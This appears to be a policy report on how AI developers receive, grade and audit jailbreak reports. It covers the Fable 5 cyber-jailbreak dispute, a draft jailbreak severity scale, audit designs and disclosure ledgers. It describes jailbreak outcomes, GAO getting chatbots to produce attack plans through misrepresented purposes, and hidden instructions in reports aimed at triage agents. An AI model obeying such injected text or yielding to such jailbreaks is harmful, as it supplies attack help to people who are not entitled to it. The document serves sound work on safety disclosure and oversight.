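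Anthropic replied the same day that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". It said it had seen the technique identify a few minor vulnerabilities that were already public, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. It objected that applying this standard across the industry would essentially stop new releases.

The government objected partly to Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, "rather than dismissing as isolated". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, also said that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak, Tom's Hardware reported. Kahn (2026) pointed out in Fortune that nobody has established when Amazon first contacted Anthropic, so outsiders can't calculate its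 response time or easily judge whether it was too slow.

About 100 security professionals asked the government in an open letter to lift the controls, arguing that several other models could review code in a similar way. The letter is useful evidence of what experts thought about the controls, but not about the report itself, because Moussouris wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report. Her review was better informed, but Anthropic had chosen her, and she also signed the letter.

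Anthropic later tested other companies' models and its own older ones. Three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, identified the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration. If these results are right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. But they don't completely answer the government's concern, since a safeguard that fails on a harmless task might also fail on a dangerous one. Anthropic replied that it deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and that a minor jailbreak unblocks some requests in this "safety margin" but not the dangerous ones. It also said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by 30 June.

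### What did Anthropic fix?

Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour described in Amazon's report, and Fable 5 returned to service on 1 July (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

In the terms of the table above, Anthropic added a filter. It says the classifier blocks "the specific technique" in over 99% of cases, and that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Anthropic doesn't say how many runs it tested or how often the classifier blocks variants. Resilient Cyber writes that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, verified the 99% figure. Anthropic describes a broader and vaguer endorsement, saying only that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

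When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which was one of the models that could identify the same vulnerabilities when Anthropic tested them. Some users may therefore still get the help that the filter was supposed to stop. This is consistent with Anthropic's view that the help was never dangerous, but if Anthropic is right, the fix did more to end the dispute than to reduce the risk.

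Anthropic acknowledged that the filter also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had warned before the repair that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argued that the repair had done this, because finding and fixing bugs is the daily work of defence. Neither she nor Anthropic gives figures for how many requests the filter wrongly blocks. A published retest that included harmless requests would have supplied them.

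### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The two sides had no shared way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale is modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria.

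| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers can already get the same help from other tools | The jailbreak gives expert-level help or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
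| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | The technique is already public |

The sum of the scores gives one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A zero for capability gain ends the assessment at CJS-0. Assessors may raise the calculated level, for example when no repair is likely soon, but may not lower it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a public prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many kinds of attack would rate CJS-4, while getting a model to reproduce a standard database attack from common tutorials would rate CJS-0.

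Anthropic's main example is Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in a widely used logging tool that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell that month, before any other tool could, would have received a high rating. A jailbreak that gets a model to do the same thing today rates CJS-0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell and attackers no longer need the model to find it.

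This is a sensible way to measure added risk, but it means a report can become less serious while it waits for the developer to act. If rival models catch up in that time, an unrepaired jailbreak may fall to CJS-0, and the developer could close it as informational. Developers should therefore record the level both when a report arrives and when they close it. Based on Anthropic's own test results, Amazon's finding would probably have rated CJS-0 from the start.

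A jailbreak gets a lower discoverability score if it took specialist work to find and the reporter keeps it confidential, and a higher one if the reporter posts it online. The difference reflects the immediate danger, but developers should take care that it doesn't lead them to handle confidential reports last.

Other scales weigh the same facts differently. 0DIN, a bounty programme for AI flaws, scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10, and its *Jailbreak Evaluation* bases 40% of the score on the share of vendors and models affected. A jailbreak that works on everything 0DIN tests gets four points for that alone. On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak scores lower if other models offer the same help. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the US think tank CNAS, proposes another criterion, depth, which is whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a longer conversation or an agent's extended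 task.

None of these scales can set a deadline for a fix by itself. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak poses a very different risk in a customer service chatbot than in an agent with access to a company's live systems. For similar reasons, CISA no longer bases federal deadlines for software repairs on CVSS scores. Anthropic's scale also covers only cyberattacks, so Mira's overdose report would have no rating.

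### Who should grade a report?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but object that developers still grade reports about their own models. Companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to rate a successful jailbreak as minor. The rule against lowering a calculated score gives little protection, because the same company can choose low scores for the four criteria.

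Reporters have the opposite incentive, to overstate severity, when a bounty pays more for severe flaws. Amazon's position was more complicated because it is a major investor in Anthropic and helped draft the scale after its own report had led to the shutdown.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting reporters appeal to an independent expert, who would apply published criteria. A developer's leadership would have to sign off on any decision to override the expert, and the override would appear in published statistics. One override might be justified, but a company that overrode its experts in half of all appeals would have to explain why. CNAS would give the government a larger role, recommending that CAISI and the National Security Agency run a standing process to reproduce a reported attack, try variants and test other companies' models before deciding how to respond. In June, this process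 could have tested Anthropic's main claim, that other models could do the same, before the model went offline.

Industry still controls the rating scales. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a system for rating jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, according to Ferreira (2026) in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. A common scale would make it easier to notice when two companies rate the same jailbreak differently. Resilient Cyber would prefer an organisation with wider membership to maintain it, such as the security nonprofit OWASP, which is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities.

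An independent expert would also need evidence from the first assessment. If Mira's analyst had rejected her report after three harmless answers, the expert could overturn that decision quickly, provided the developer had recorded the prompts, the number of runs and the model version. Without that record, the expert would have to test whatever model was available, and harmless answers from it wouldn't show whether the analyst had been right.

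## How can an outsider audit a developer's reporting channel?

The developer holds most of the records that would settle such an appeal, but an outsider still has four ways to learn how it handles reports. Auditors can report real flaws and time the responses, or reporters can keep a shared register of their reports and the outcomes. If the developer cooperates, it can let an inspector read its internal records or publish a ledger with a dated entry for each report.

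| Design | What it can show | What it can't show | Needs the developer's help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test reports | Whether and when the developer answers, and whether the sender's identity matters | Why a report stalled, or how the developer handles the most dangerous flaws | No |
| Reporters' register | How real reports fared, as far as their senders could tell | How typical those reports are, or what happened inside the company | No |
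| Record inspection | Reasons for decisions, internal delays, fixes that nobody announced | Reports that left no trace in any system | Yes |
| Public ledger | Whether the developer later altered or dropped an entry | Whether every report has an entry, or whether a fix works | Yes |

### Test reports under the EU's hate-speech code

The European Commission has used test reports since 2016 to check how social media companies handle complaints about illegal hate speech. For a few weeks at a time, civil society groups report posts and record what each company does. According to *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech*, a group first reports a post through the ordinary channel. If the company ignores the report, the group tries again through a channel reserved for "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports the company has agreed to treat as reliable. The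 groups send their results to the Commission, which publishes them. Twelve organisations took part in the first round and 36 in the seventh, in 2022.

The 24-hour figures below come from the European Commission's *EU Code of Conduct against online hate speech* (2022), and the removal figures come from the Commission's account of the seventh round.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices reviewed within 24 hours | 90.4% | 81% | 64.4% |
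| Content removed | 71% | 62.5% | 63.6% |

The groups also recorded whether the companies gave them feedback on their notices. Pingen reports in the legal journal eucrim that the share of notices that received feedback fell from 67.1% to 60.3% in the 2021 round, but the Commission found that the quality of feedback improved in 2022. Quick reviews fell by almost 17 percentage points in 2022 while removals rose slightly, which an audit that measured only speed would have missed.

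In the 2022 round, the groups sent 2,765 notices through ordinary channels and 869 through trusted-flagger channels. Following the same post through both channels is fairer than comparing their overall removal rates, because the trusted-flagger channel receives some posts that a company has already ignored once, and these are probably harder cases. Even then, a company that ignores an ordinary user and removes the post for a trusted flagger may only be responding to being asked again. The groups could check this by sending some of the repeat requests as ordinary users.

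Another weakness of the removal rate is that the groups themselves decide which posts are illegal, so a company that leaves a post up may be right. An auditor of AI developers should therefore ask an independent tester to reproduce each flaw before reporting it.

The EU has since revised the code. CADE's *First results published under revised EU code on illegal hate speech* reports that the first results combine a test of how quickly platforms respond with the platforms' self-assessments. The European Commission publishes both and invites others to look for gaps. The same approach would work well for AI. If a developer reported a median response time of two days and the testers had waited ten, the developer would have to explain the difference.

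### Emails to thousands of website owners

Security researchers have run much larger tests. In *Hey, You Have a Problem* (2016), Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues tried to warn the owners of more than 44,000 vulnerable websites. They sent 35,832 reports, but only 2,064 (5.8%) reached someone. When an owner read a report, the chance of a fix was about 40%. At that rate, the 2,064 reports would have led to roughly 830 fixes, or 2.3% of all reports sent.

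Most of the owners never saw the message, so the researchers would have been wrong to conclude that every owner who didn't reply was unwilling to act. An auditor of AI developers should record separately whether a report bounced, received an automatic acknowledgement or got no response.

The experiment also had a control group of websites whose owners received no warning. After a month, 74.5% of the web applications were still exploitable. The warned sites did better than the control group by a small but statistically significant margin, so the researchers could not attribute most of the repairs to their emails.

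AI developers keep replacing their models and filters, so a reported flaw may disappear for unrelated reasons. To account for this, an auditor could collect 40 minor flaws, report 20 chosen at random immediately, and report the other 20 a month later. If 12 of the reported flaws and 9 of the unreported ones had disappeared by the end of that month, only about 3 of the 12 fixes would be due to the reports.

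The paper also compared several ways of reaching the site owners, including through the contacts listed in domain registrations and through the companies hosting the sites. Stock and colleagues' *Errata Slip* later corrected the fix rates for these methods, so anyone citing those rates should use the corrected figures.

A follow-up, *Didn't You Hear Me?* (Stock, 2018), covered more than 24,000 domains and tested three kinds of email: one from a named person, one from a sender called "Vulnerability Notification" and one with a digital signature. The team later excluded another 790 domains from the experiment. One hosting company was responsible for 30% of the affected sites in that group, and a recipient that large can distort an average. An audit that sent half its reports to OpenAI would have the same problem if it presented the result as an industry average.

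*Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) explains that finding the right contact is a major obstacle in such studies. This is easier for an auditor of AI developers, who can look up the channels by hand because there are few large developers. But with so few recipients, each has to receive many reports before the results mean much.

### A paired test of known and unknown senders

Kuszmar and Jones both got further with their reports once an institution or the press took an interest. An auditor could test whether a developer's response depends on who sends the report. The auditor would collect 40 confirmed flaws in one developer's models and sort them into 20 pairs of similar kind and severity. For each pair, the auditor would toss a coin to decide which flaw to report under the name of a well-known institution and which under the name of someone unknown to the developer. All 40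 reports would use the same form and channel.

After 30 days, the developer has sent a substantive response to 16 of the 20 reports from known institutions and 8 of the 20 from unknown senders. The gap is 80% − 40% = 40 percentage points. Its standard error is:

√(0.8 × 0.2/20 + 0.4 × 0.6/20) = √0.02 ≈ 0.141

The 95% interval is 40 ± 1.96 × 14.1, or roughly 12 to 68 points. This is good evidence that the sender matters, but the interval is too wide to estimate the size of the effect precisely.

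The formula treats the two groups as separate samples, although the auditor matched them. A paired analysis uses only the pairs in which one sender got an answer and the other didn't. Suppose that, out of 20 pairs, both senders got an answer in seven, neither did in three, only the known sender did in nine, and only the unknown sender did in one. If the name made no difference, each sender would be equally likely to be the one answered in each of the last ten pairs, and a split of 9 to 1 or more uneven, in either direction, would occur about 2% of the time.

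A smaller gap would be much harder to establish. With 14 answers against 10, the gap would be 20 points, with an interval from about −10 to 50, which includes zero. To narrow the margin in the first example from 28 points to 10, the auditor would need about 154 reports from each kind of sender, and no safety team should have to read 308 extra reports for a study. The auditor could instead send four pairs to each of five developers. That would help show whether strangers fare worse across the industry, but not which developer treats them worst.

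The auditor had confirmed all 40 flaws, but 12 of the 20 unknown senders still had no answer after a month. A developer might defend the gap by saying that known institutions send better reports. That is a reasonable basis for reading their reports first, but it doesn't justify leaving valid reports from other senders unanswered for that long.

### Sending test reports ethically

Auditors should report only real flaws. A made-up flaw wastes time that people could spend on a real one, and it may lead a cautious developer to block harmless requests. Auditors should also use real senders, such as little-known researchers who volunteer to report under their own names.

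The test should exclude serious flaws. An auditor who finds one should tell the developer immediately, through the fastest route available. This means the test can't measure how developers treat the most important reports.

An audit should also limit how much work it creates for the developer's staff. When Anthropic has many findings about one software project, it says it first tries to settle with the maintainers how quickly they can handle them. Warning the safety team would spoil the test, but a senior executive could agree to, say, ten test reports over six months without knowing the dates.

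*Large scale vulnerability notifications research* describes a project in which CISPA, a German security research centre, never tries to exploit the flaws it finds and lets website owners opt out of its checks. An opt-out is more awkward in an audit, because the developers with the worst channels have the most reason to use it. The auditor could respect a developer's refusal and publish the fact that it refused. After the test, the auditor should tell the developer which reports were part of it, so that the company can dispute the results.

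### How four companies answered the Government Accountability Office

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and got all four to produce feasible attack plans. GAO describes the tests in *Artificial Intelligence*, published in November.

GAO told the companies about its results. It interviewed officials from all four, who generally replied that they would continue to improve safety, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes letters from three of them. OpenAI wrote that it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and judged that three fell short of its current policy. Anthropic conceded that a determined tester can sometimes get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose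 of a request. SpaceXAI pointed out that the output came from paid US accounts, which have their own moderation rules.

OpenAI's letter at least shows that someone assessed the evidence. But GAO is a federal agency and dealt with company officials directly, so its tests can't show what would have happened if the same findings had been sent to a safety inbox. None of the passages Brinsa quotes gives a date for a fix.

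Two companies deleted parts of the chat history the day after testing, and GAO couldn't tell whether this was a safeguard or an error. Auditors should therefore save their own copies as they test.

### A register kept by reporters

Test reports are artificial and stop when the study ends. An ongoing register could track real reports for years. Reporters would enter the date, the developer, the channel, the kind of flaw and their own severity rating, and the register's operators would ask them for updates after 7, 30 and 90 days.

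The most important rule is that people register a report when they send it, before they know how the developer will respond. This avoids much of the bias in published accounts. If someone registers a report only after three months of silence, the auditor should count that case separately. If a reporter stops answering follow-up questions, the auditor can treat the case as censored and use the Kaplan–Meier method.

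CERT/CC's notices are a partial precedent, since they give the date each company heard about a flaw and any statement it made. Because those entries can be incomplete, a register should also let developers add their own dates and dispute entries.

A collection of unfixed jailbreaks would attract attackers, so the register shouldn't hold the prompts. It could hold a commitment hash of each report instead. The hash would show that Mira had written her report by a certain day, but not that she had sent it. She could supply most of the missing evidence by forwarding the developer's automatic acknowledgement to the register.

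The register's members would still be unrepresentative. Professional researchers would use it, but a hospital pharmacist probably wouldn't, and people in the biology bounties may be unable to because of their non-disclosure agreements. The register would be better at detecting a change, such as a developer's median response time doubling over a year, than at measuring how the average user fares.

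### Inspecting the developer's own records

Only an inspector with access inside the company can find out why a developer rejected a report or where a fix was held up. The developer has to grant that access unless a law requires an audit, and it shouldn't choose which cases the inspector reviews.

For a given quarter, the inspector could check every severe report, the oldest open tickets, and random samples of reports marked fixed, rejected, duplicate and "informative". The sample of rejections should be large, because a wrongly rejected flaw stays in the product after its report leaves the queue. If the inspector checks 59 random rejections and finds none mishandled, the 95% upper bound on the share of rejections mishandled is about 5%, by the same calculation as for clean retests.

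The inspector would then follow each report through the company. For Mira's, the trail would be:

1. The mail server's record of when her email arrived.
2. The ticket, with the time someone created it, which may be days after the email arrived.
3. The triage notes, with the prompts tried, the number of runs, the model version and any change to the severity rating.
4. The decision, the reason for it and the name of the person who made it.
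5. The change log, with the date the filter went live in each product.
6. The retest results, which the inspector can check by running the prompts again.
7. The messages to Mira, compared with the copies she kept.

The inspector can also work backwards by picking some recent filter changes and asking what prompted each one. If an engineer fixed a flaw after a private message from a researcher, the fix may appear in the change log without a matching report in the tracker.

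Reports that nobody logged are the hardest to find, because a sample of logged reports can't include them. The inspector has to look in places like the raw mail logs, the spam folder, the customer support system or the bounty platform's export. Searching support tickets for words like "jailbreak" might turn up people who received a link to an FAQ page, as one person who sent OpenAI a report did.

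An inspector can use a second list to estimate how many reports are missing from the developer's log. Suppose the developer logged 120 reports in a quarter, and the reporters' register lists 50 sent to that developer in the same period. If 40 of those 50 are in the developer's log, the log seems to include about 80% of all reports. That puts the true total at 120/0.8 = 150, with 30 missing. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations by catching, marking and recapturing animals. With only 50 reports in the register, the plausible range for the total is wide, from about 135 to 179.

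The method assumes that a report in the register is no more likely to be in the log than any other report. But experienced researchers are probably more likely both to register a report and to get the developer to log it, so the true number of missing reports would be higher than 30. The inspector could plant test reports as a second check.

An inspector will see dangerous prompts and personal data, so some confidentiality is unavoidable. The confidentiality agreement should still let the inspector publish the sampling method, the number of cases and the number of failures of each kind. Otherwise the public has to rely on the developer's account of what the inspection found.

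### Anthropic's ledger of flaws in other people's software

The best working example of a public ledger covers reports that an AI developer sends rather than receives. Anthropic uses its Claude models to find vulnerabilities in open-source software and reports them to the volunteers and companies who maintain it. The maintainers then have to respond.

*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a May post to a security mailing list, copies the first published totals. Anthropic (2026) gives the later totals.

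| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |

By November, maintainers had also acknowledged 3,635 of the reports, or 71%. At least 3,006 of these had no fix that Anthropic knew of, even if every patched vulnerability was among them.

By November, maintainers had had more time to patch the reports from the spring, so the rise from 6% to 12% doesn't prove that they got faster. The share of each month's reports patched within 90 days would be more informative.

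The totals also mix two kinds of report. Outside security firms had checked 1,862 of the findings, and Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly, with a warning that they may contain false positives. Lbath and colleagues count 165 fixes among the direct reports. If that count is right, maintainers had fixed about 5% of the direct reports and about 25% of the checked ones. A developer could expect similar differences between the well-prepared and raw reports it receives.

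### What a commitment hash can prove

Anthropic can't publish the details of an unpatched vulnerability, so it publishes a commitment hash first. According to its *About this dashboard* (2026), Anthropic puts the finding into a document with a fixed format, which includes the project, the bug's location, its severity ratings and the steps to reproduce it. Anthropic then uses a standard formula, SHA-3-512, to turn the document into a 128-character hash, which it posts on the ledger.

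The same document always gives the same code, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the code to the document, or to write a second document with the same code. When Anthropic later publishes the document, anyone can run the formula on it and compare the result with the code on the ledger. If the two match, Anthropic hasn't changed the document since posting the code.

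Until Anthropic reports the bug to the maintainer, the public entry shows only the code and a date. Anthropic then adds the status and severity ratings, and it names the project and the kind of bug when the disclosure period ends. Anthropic says it never removes a code, even for a finding it has withdrawn.

A matching hash doesn't establish that the finding was correct, that the maintainer received it, or when it was committed. The "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash appeared on the ledger. To prove that an entry existed in May, an outsider needs a copy of the page saved in May.

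### VulnCheck's checks and Anthropic's corrections

In June, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability information, compared the ledger with other public records in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*. Garrity found only 27 fixed findings on the ledger, although Anthropic had announced 88 published advisories. Ten findings were missing from the ledger even though they had passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline. Also missing was CVE-2026-4747, the only catalogued vulnerability Anthropic had named when it launched the project.

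After Anthropic updated the ledger in late August, Garrity (2026) checked it again in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. The dashboard now showed 421 patched findings, while the ledger had 202. The main ledger contained 82 CVE numbers, but the separate CVE list had 70. Eighteen findings were patched before Anthropic reported them to the maintainers, so its reports couldn't have caused those fixes.

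Some of these gaps may have innocent causes. Anthropic's policy at the time was generally to wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full details, so a finding could count as patched on the dashboard before Anthropic revealed it on the ledger. Timing is less likely to explain why two lists of the same CVE numbers disagreed. Garrity also questioned Anthropic's claim that over 91% of its checked findings were real, noting that withdrawn and duplicate findings outnumbered fixed ones. That argument is weaker, because Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when it edits the details and creates a new one.

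Garrity compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them critical or high, and the maintainers only 51.3%. Reporters and recipients disagree about severity in AI safety too, and outsiders can measure by how much if a ledger records both ratings.

Anthropic has since made several corrections. CVE-2026-4747 is now on the list. Three of the totals, including the number of reports sent, were lower in November than in October because Anthropic had found many duplicates among its own findings and stopped counting them. It explained the drop on the site, and it crosses out mistaken advisory numbers instead of deleting them. It isn't clear whether VulnCheck's posts prompted any of this. Garrity could find the errors only because CVE numbers and software patches are public, and a jailbreak usually has neither.

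### Deadlines for others

Anthropic and OpenAI both have rules for the reports they send to other companies, and these are tougher than the terms they offer people who report to them. The Anthropic deadlines in the table come from its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* and apply to reports it sends from 1 January 2027.

| | When it reports a vulnerability to others | When others report a vulnerability to it |
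|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Aims to publish after 30 days for critical and high severity, 45 days for the rest, or after a patch if that comes first | Reporter waits for Anthropic's written permission, with no fixed date |
| OpenAI | No fixed date, but may publish without consent if the maker doesn't respond or act | Reporter waits for a fix, then arranges a date with OpenAI |

If a maintainer doesn't reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to take the report to an outside coordinator and publish when the deadline expires. It may grant 14 more days to a maintainer who is making progress. For a vulnerability that attackers are already using, the target is seven days.

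Mira's developer would have narrowly met these deadlines. It wrote to her on day 11, four days before she would have gone to a coordinator. The first filter went live on day 41, and the extension would have moved a 30-day deadline to day 44. Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a patch before it publishes full technical details. Under that practice, Mira would have waited until day 71, when the corrected filter was already in place.

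In its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI also reserves the right to publish if it and the maker disagree about severity. It says it will generally not take part in other companies' bug bounties and prefers to use security email addresses or private reports on GitHub, although it sends many of the people who report problems to it to a bounty platform.

Both columns of the table concern security vulnerabilities, so the difficulty of repairing a model's behaviour can't explain the difference between them. An auditor could reasonably judge how each company handles the reports it receives by the rules it sets for reports it sends to others. For example, the auditor could report how often Anthropic went 15 days without answering someone who had sent it a report.

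### Could a ledger work for incoming reports?

A developer could post a hash for every safety report to a ledger on the day the report arrives. Its system would hash Mira's report together with a long random number, post the result, and email her the number and the exact document it hashed. Without the random number, an attacker could guess the text of a short, predictable report and test each guess against the ledger. Mira could check the same day that her report was there. The developer would add "fix planned" on day 11, "filter live" on day 41 and "retested" on day 58.

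Anthropic has little reason to leave findings out of its current ledger, because it is the reporter and gains from showing how much it has found. A developer keeping a ledger of the reports it receives would have a reason to omit some, because it looks better with fewer. That ledger would therefore depend on reporters to notice missing entries and complain, preferably to a register that the developer doesn't control.

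Some reports could never become public, even after a fix. A biology jailbreak may still work on another company's model, but nobody could verify the report's hash without seeing the document. The developer could split such a report in two, with one hash for a publishable summary and another for the dangerous part, which an inspector could check in private. It might also need to delay publishing the severity ratings of open reports, since attackers who saw a sudden run of critical entries would know there was something to look for.

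In-product flags need a different arrangement, because there are thousands of them and the users who submit them won't check a ledger. Each night, the developer could compute one hash of that day's flags. Even a year later, an inspector could then tell whether anyone had edited or deleted a flag since that night.

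## Why do reports go unanswered, and would a shared intake body help?

A ledger could show that a report went unanswered, but not why. The usual explanations are that developers receive too many reports, that people send them to the wrong place, that a confirmed flaw is embarrassing, and that a written record could help someone sue. Some developers also argue that jailbreaks don't belong in bounty programmes.

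### Too many reports

AI has made vulnerability reports much easier to write, but people still have to check them. Elastic's bounty program received more reports in the first half of 2026 than in 2024 and 2025 combined, and a senior engineer there spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical report. At that pace, 1,390 reports would take about 700 to 1,400 hours, enough to occupy one or two engineers for the six months.

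Bugcrowd, which hosts OpenAI's bounties, said that submissions more than quadrupled during three weeks in March 2026 and that most were false positives or low-quality AI findings, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. GitHub has also described a sharp increase in reports that don't demonstrate any real security impact. Several programmes have closed or restricted access:

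- Google stopped accepting product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty on 1 October 2026. It blamed automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", and promised an update in early 2027, as Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, reports. Google had already warned about the surge in March, according to Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*.
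- The data transfer tool curl ended its bounty in January. The share of reports that turned out to be real had fallen from over 15% to below 5% in 2025, writes its founder, Stenberg (2026), in *The pressure*, and earlier posts.
- The software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April.
- Node.js, a widely used programming platform, now requires a minimum reputation score on HackerOne. Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* tells new researchers to contact the security team through a Slack workspace instead.
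- Apple introduced a limit in June on how many reports each researcher can have open, according to Ticong (2026), in *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings*.

A reputation requirement keeps out a lot of junk, but it would also keep out Mira, who has never reported anything before.

Better filters can't solve the whole problem, because many of the new reports are good. Reports to curl slowed after it dropped its rewards, but then returned at four to five times the 2024 rate, and Stenberg says their quality is now far higher than ever. He spends almost all his days checking reports and writing patches. Rice, in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis*, describes a similar pattern across HackerOne. Submissions reached 46,947 in March 2026, 76% more than a year earlier, and the valid share stayed at roughly 25%, but companies fixed only about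 19% more vulnerabilities. At those rates, if companies received 100 valid reports and fixed 100 vulnerabilities a month a year ago, they would now receive 176 and fix 119, and their backlog would grow by 57 every month. Rice has an interest in this conclusion because he co-founded HackerOne, which sells help with checking reports, but Stenberg describes the same change and has no such interest.

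The volume of reports is a weaker explanation for why AI developers don't reply. CERT/CC sent its notice about two jailbreaks to seven companies in spring 2025, and Barton-Cooper emailed xAI that October, both well before the surge of March 2026. A notice from CERT/CC is also easy to distinguish from junk. These figures all concern software vulnerabilities, mostly in programmes that pay or used to pay, so they don't show how many jailbreak reports reach a safety address that offers no payment.

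AI developers are also better placed than most to automate the work. Elastic's agent costs roughly $2 per report, or under $3,000 for all 1,390. It needs careful supervision, because in over 30% of analyses, early versions repeated the reporter's description of the problem without checking it. A report can also contain hidden instructions to the agent, so Elastic doesn't let the agent send messages or close reports by itself.

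### The wrong address

Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers didn't know about existing reporting channels, particularly those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report. Even published rules on which reports are accepted can be hard to apply. Google, for example, defines four categories of prompt attack, accepts reports of three in its reward programme and sends reports of the fourth elsewhere.

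Misrouting explains some of the failures. Microsoft's reviewer closed Shane Jones's first report because it had reached a team that monitored networks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have also needed personal contacts to get findings to the right people. But misrouting doesn't explain every failure. Barton-Cooper used the address that xAI gives for model issues and received only an automated response.

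Forms can also omit questions that recipients need answered to set priorities. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know whether a reporter has published a flaw or is about to. Of the 12 systems in the survey, only CERT/CC and Google asked about this on their forms.

### Embarrassment

A developer that worries about its reputation might fix a flaw quietly and avoid confirming it in writing. CERT/CC's notice fits this pattern, since it records a statement from only one of the seven companies but reports that various vendors changed their services. However, the record would look the same if busy teams had fixed the problem and forgotten to reply.

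Silence also stops protecting a company once the report becomes public. Jones and Barton-Cooper both went public, and their stories included the missing replies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure led Anthropic to open its cyber jailbreak programme. If they are right, concern for reputation can make a developer more responsive once other people know about a flaw.

### Could an answer help someone sue?

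In a negligence case, an injured person generally has to show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. It helps to show that the company knew about the danger, and an internal ticket marked "valid, severe, no fix planned" would be excellent evidence of that. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that a developer has a perverse incentive to leave a jailbreak report unacknowledged. They quote legal scholars who warned in 2024 that "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence."

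But ignoring a report may also count against the company. Negligence law generally considers what a company should have known as well as what it knew, and the reporter still has a copy of the email. Suppose a patient had taken the dangerous dose on day 30 of Mira's case. If the developer had ignored the report, the patient's lawyer could show the court Mira's email and the automatic acknowledgement, and argue that a careful company would have read it. If the developer had investigated, its records would show that by day 10 it had reproduced the flaw and decided to fix it. That might not win the case, since the chatbot was still recommending the dose on day 30, but it would be a better defence than an unread email. The worst record would show that the developer confirmed a serious flaw and then did nothing.

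There is some evidence that developers worry about liability. In April 2026 OpenAI testified in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to frontier AI, and it withdrew its support after a public backlash. Anthropic lobbied against the bill from the start. OpenAI's testimony shows that it wanted protection from lawsuits, but not that any developer ignored reports to avoid being sued. OpenAI and Anthropic both invite safety reports, which creates records that a developer trying to avoid liability would not want. Both also promise to acknowledge security reports, even though an unrepaired security flaw can lead to a lawsuit. Liability may affect how carefully staff word a reply, but there is little evidence that it explains most unanswered reports.

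### Should bounties cover jailbreaks?

Many jailbreak reports fail simply because the developer has decided in advance not to handle them through its bounty. There are good arguments for this policy.

A bounty works best for a separate bug that engineers can find, fix and close. *Openai bug bounty chatgpt no jailbreak*, a news report on the launch of OpenAI's first bounty in 2023, says the company argued that model safety issues "do not fit well within a bug bounty program" because they are not discrete bugs. If Mira's developer paid her for the television doctor, someone else could submit a doctor in a novel, and a language model could write a thousand more versions overnight. The developer would have to decide whether these were a thousand flaws or one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave themselves provide some support for this worry, since research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal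 jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques.

Vassilev's proof about guardrails suggests that complete repair may also be impossible, so the developer could keep spending on repairs without ever finishing. Each new filter may block more harmless requests too.

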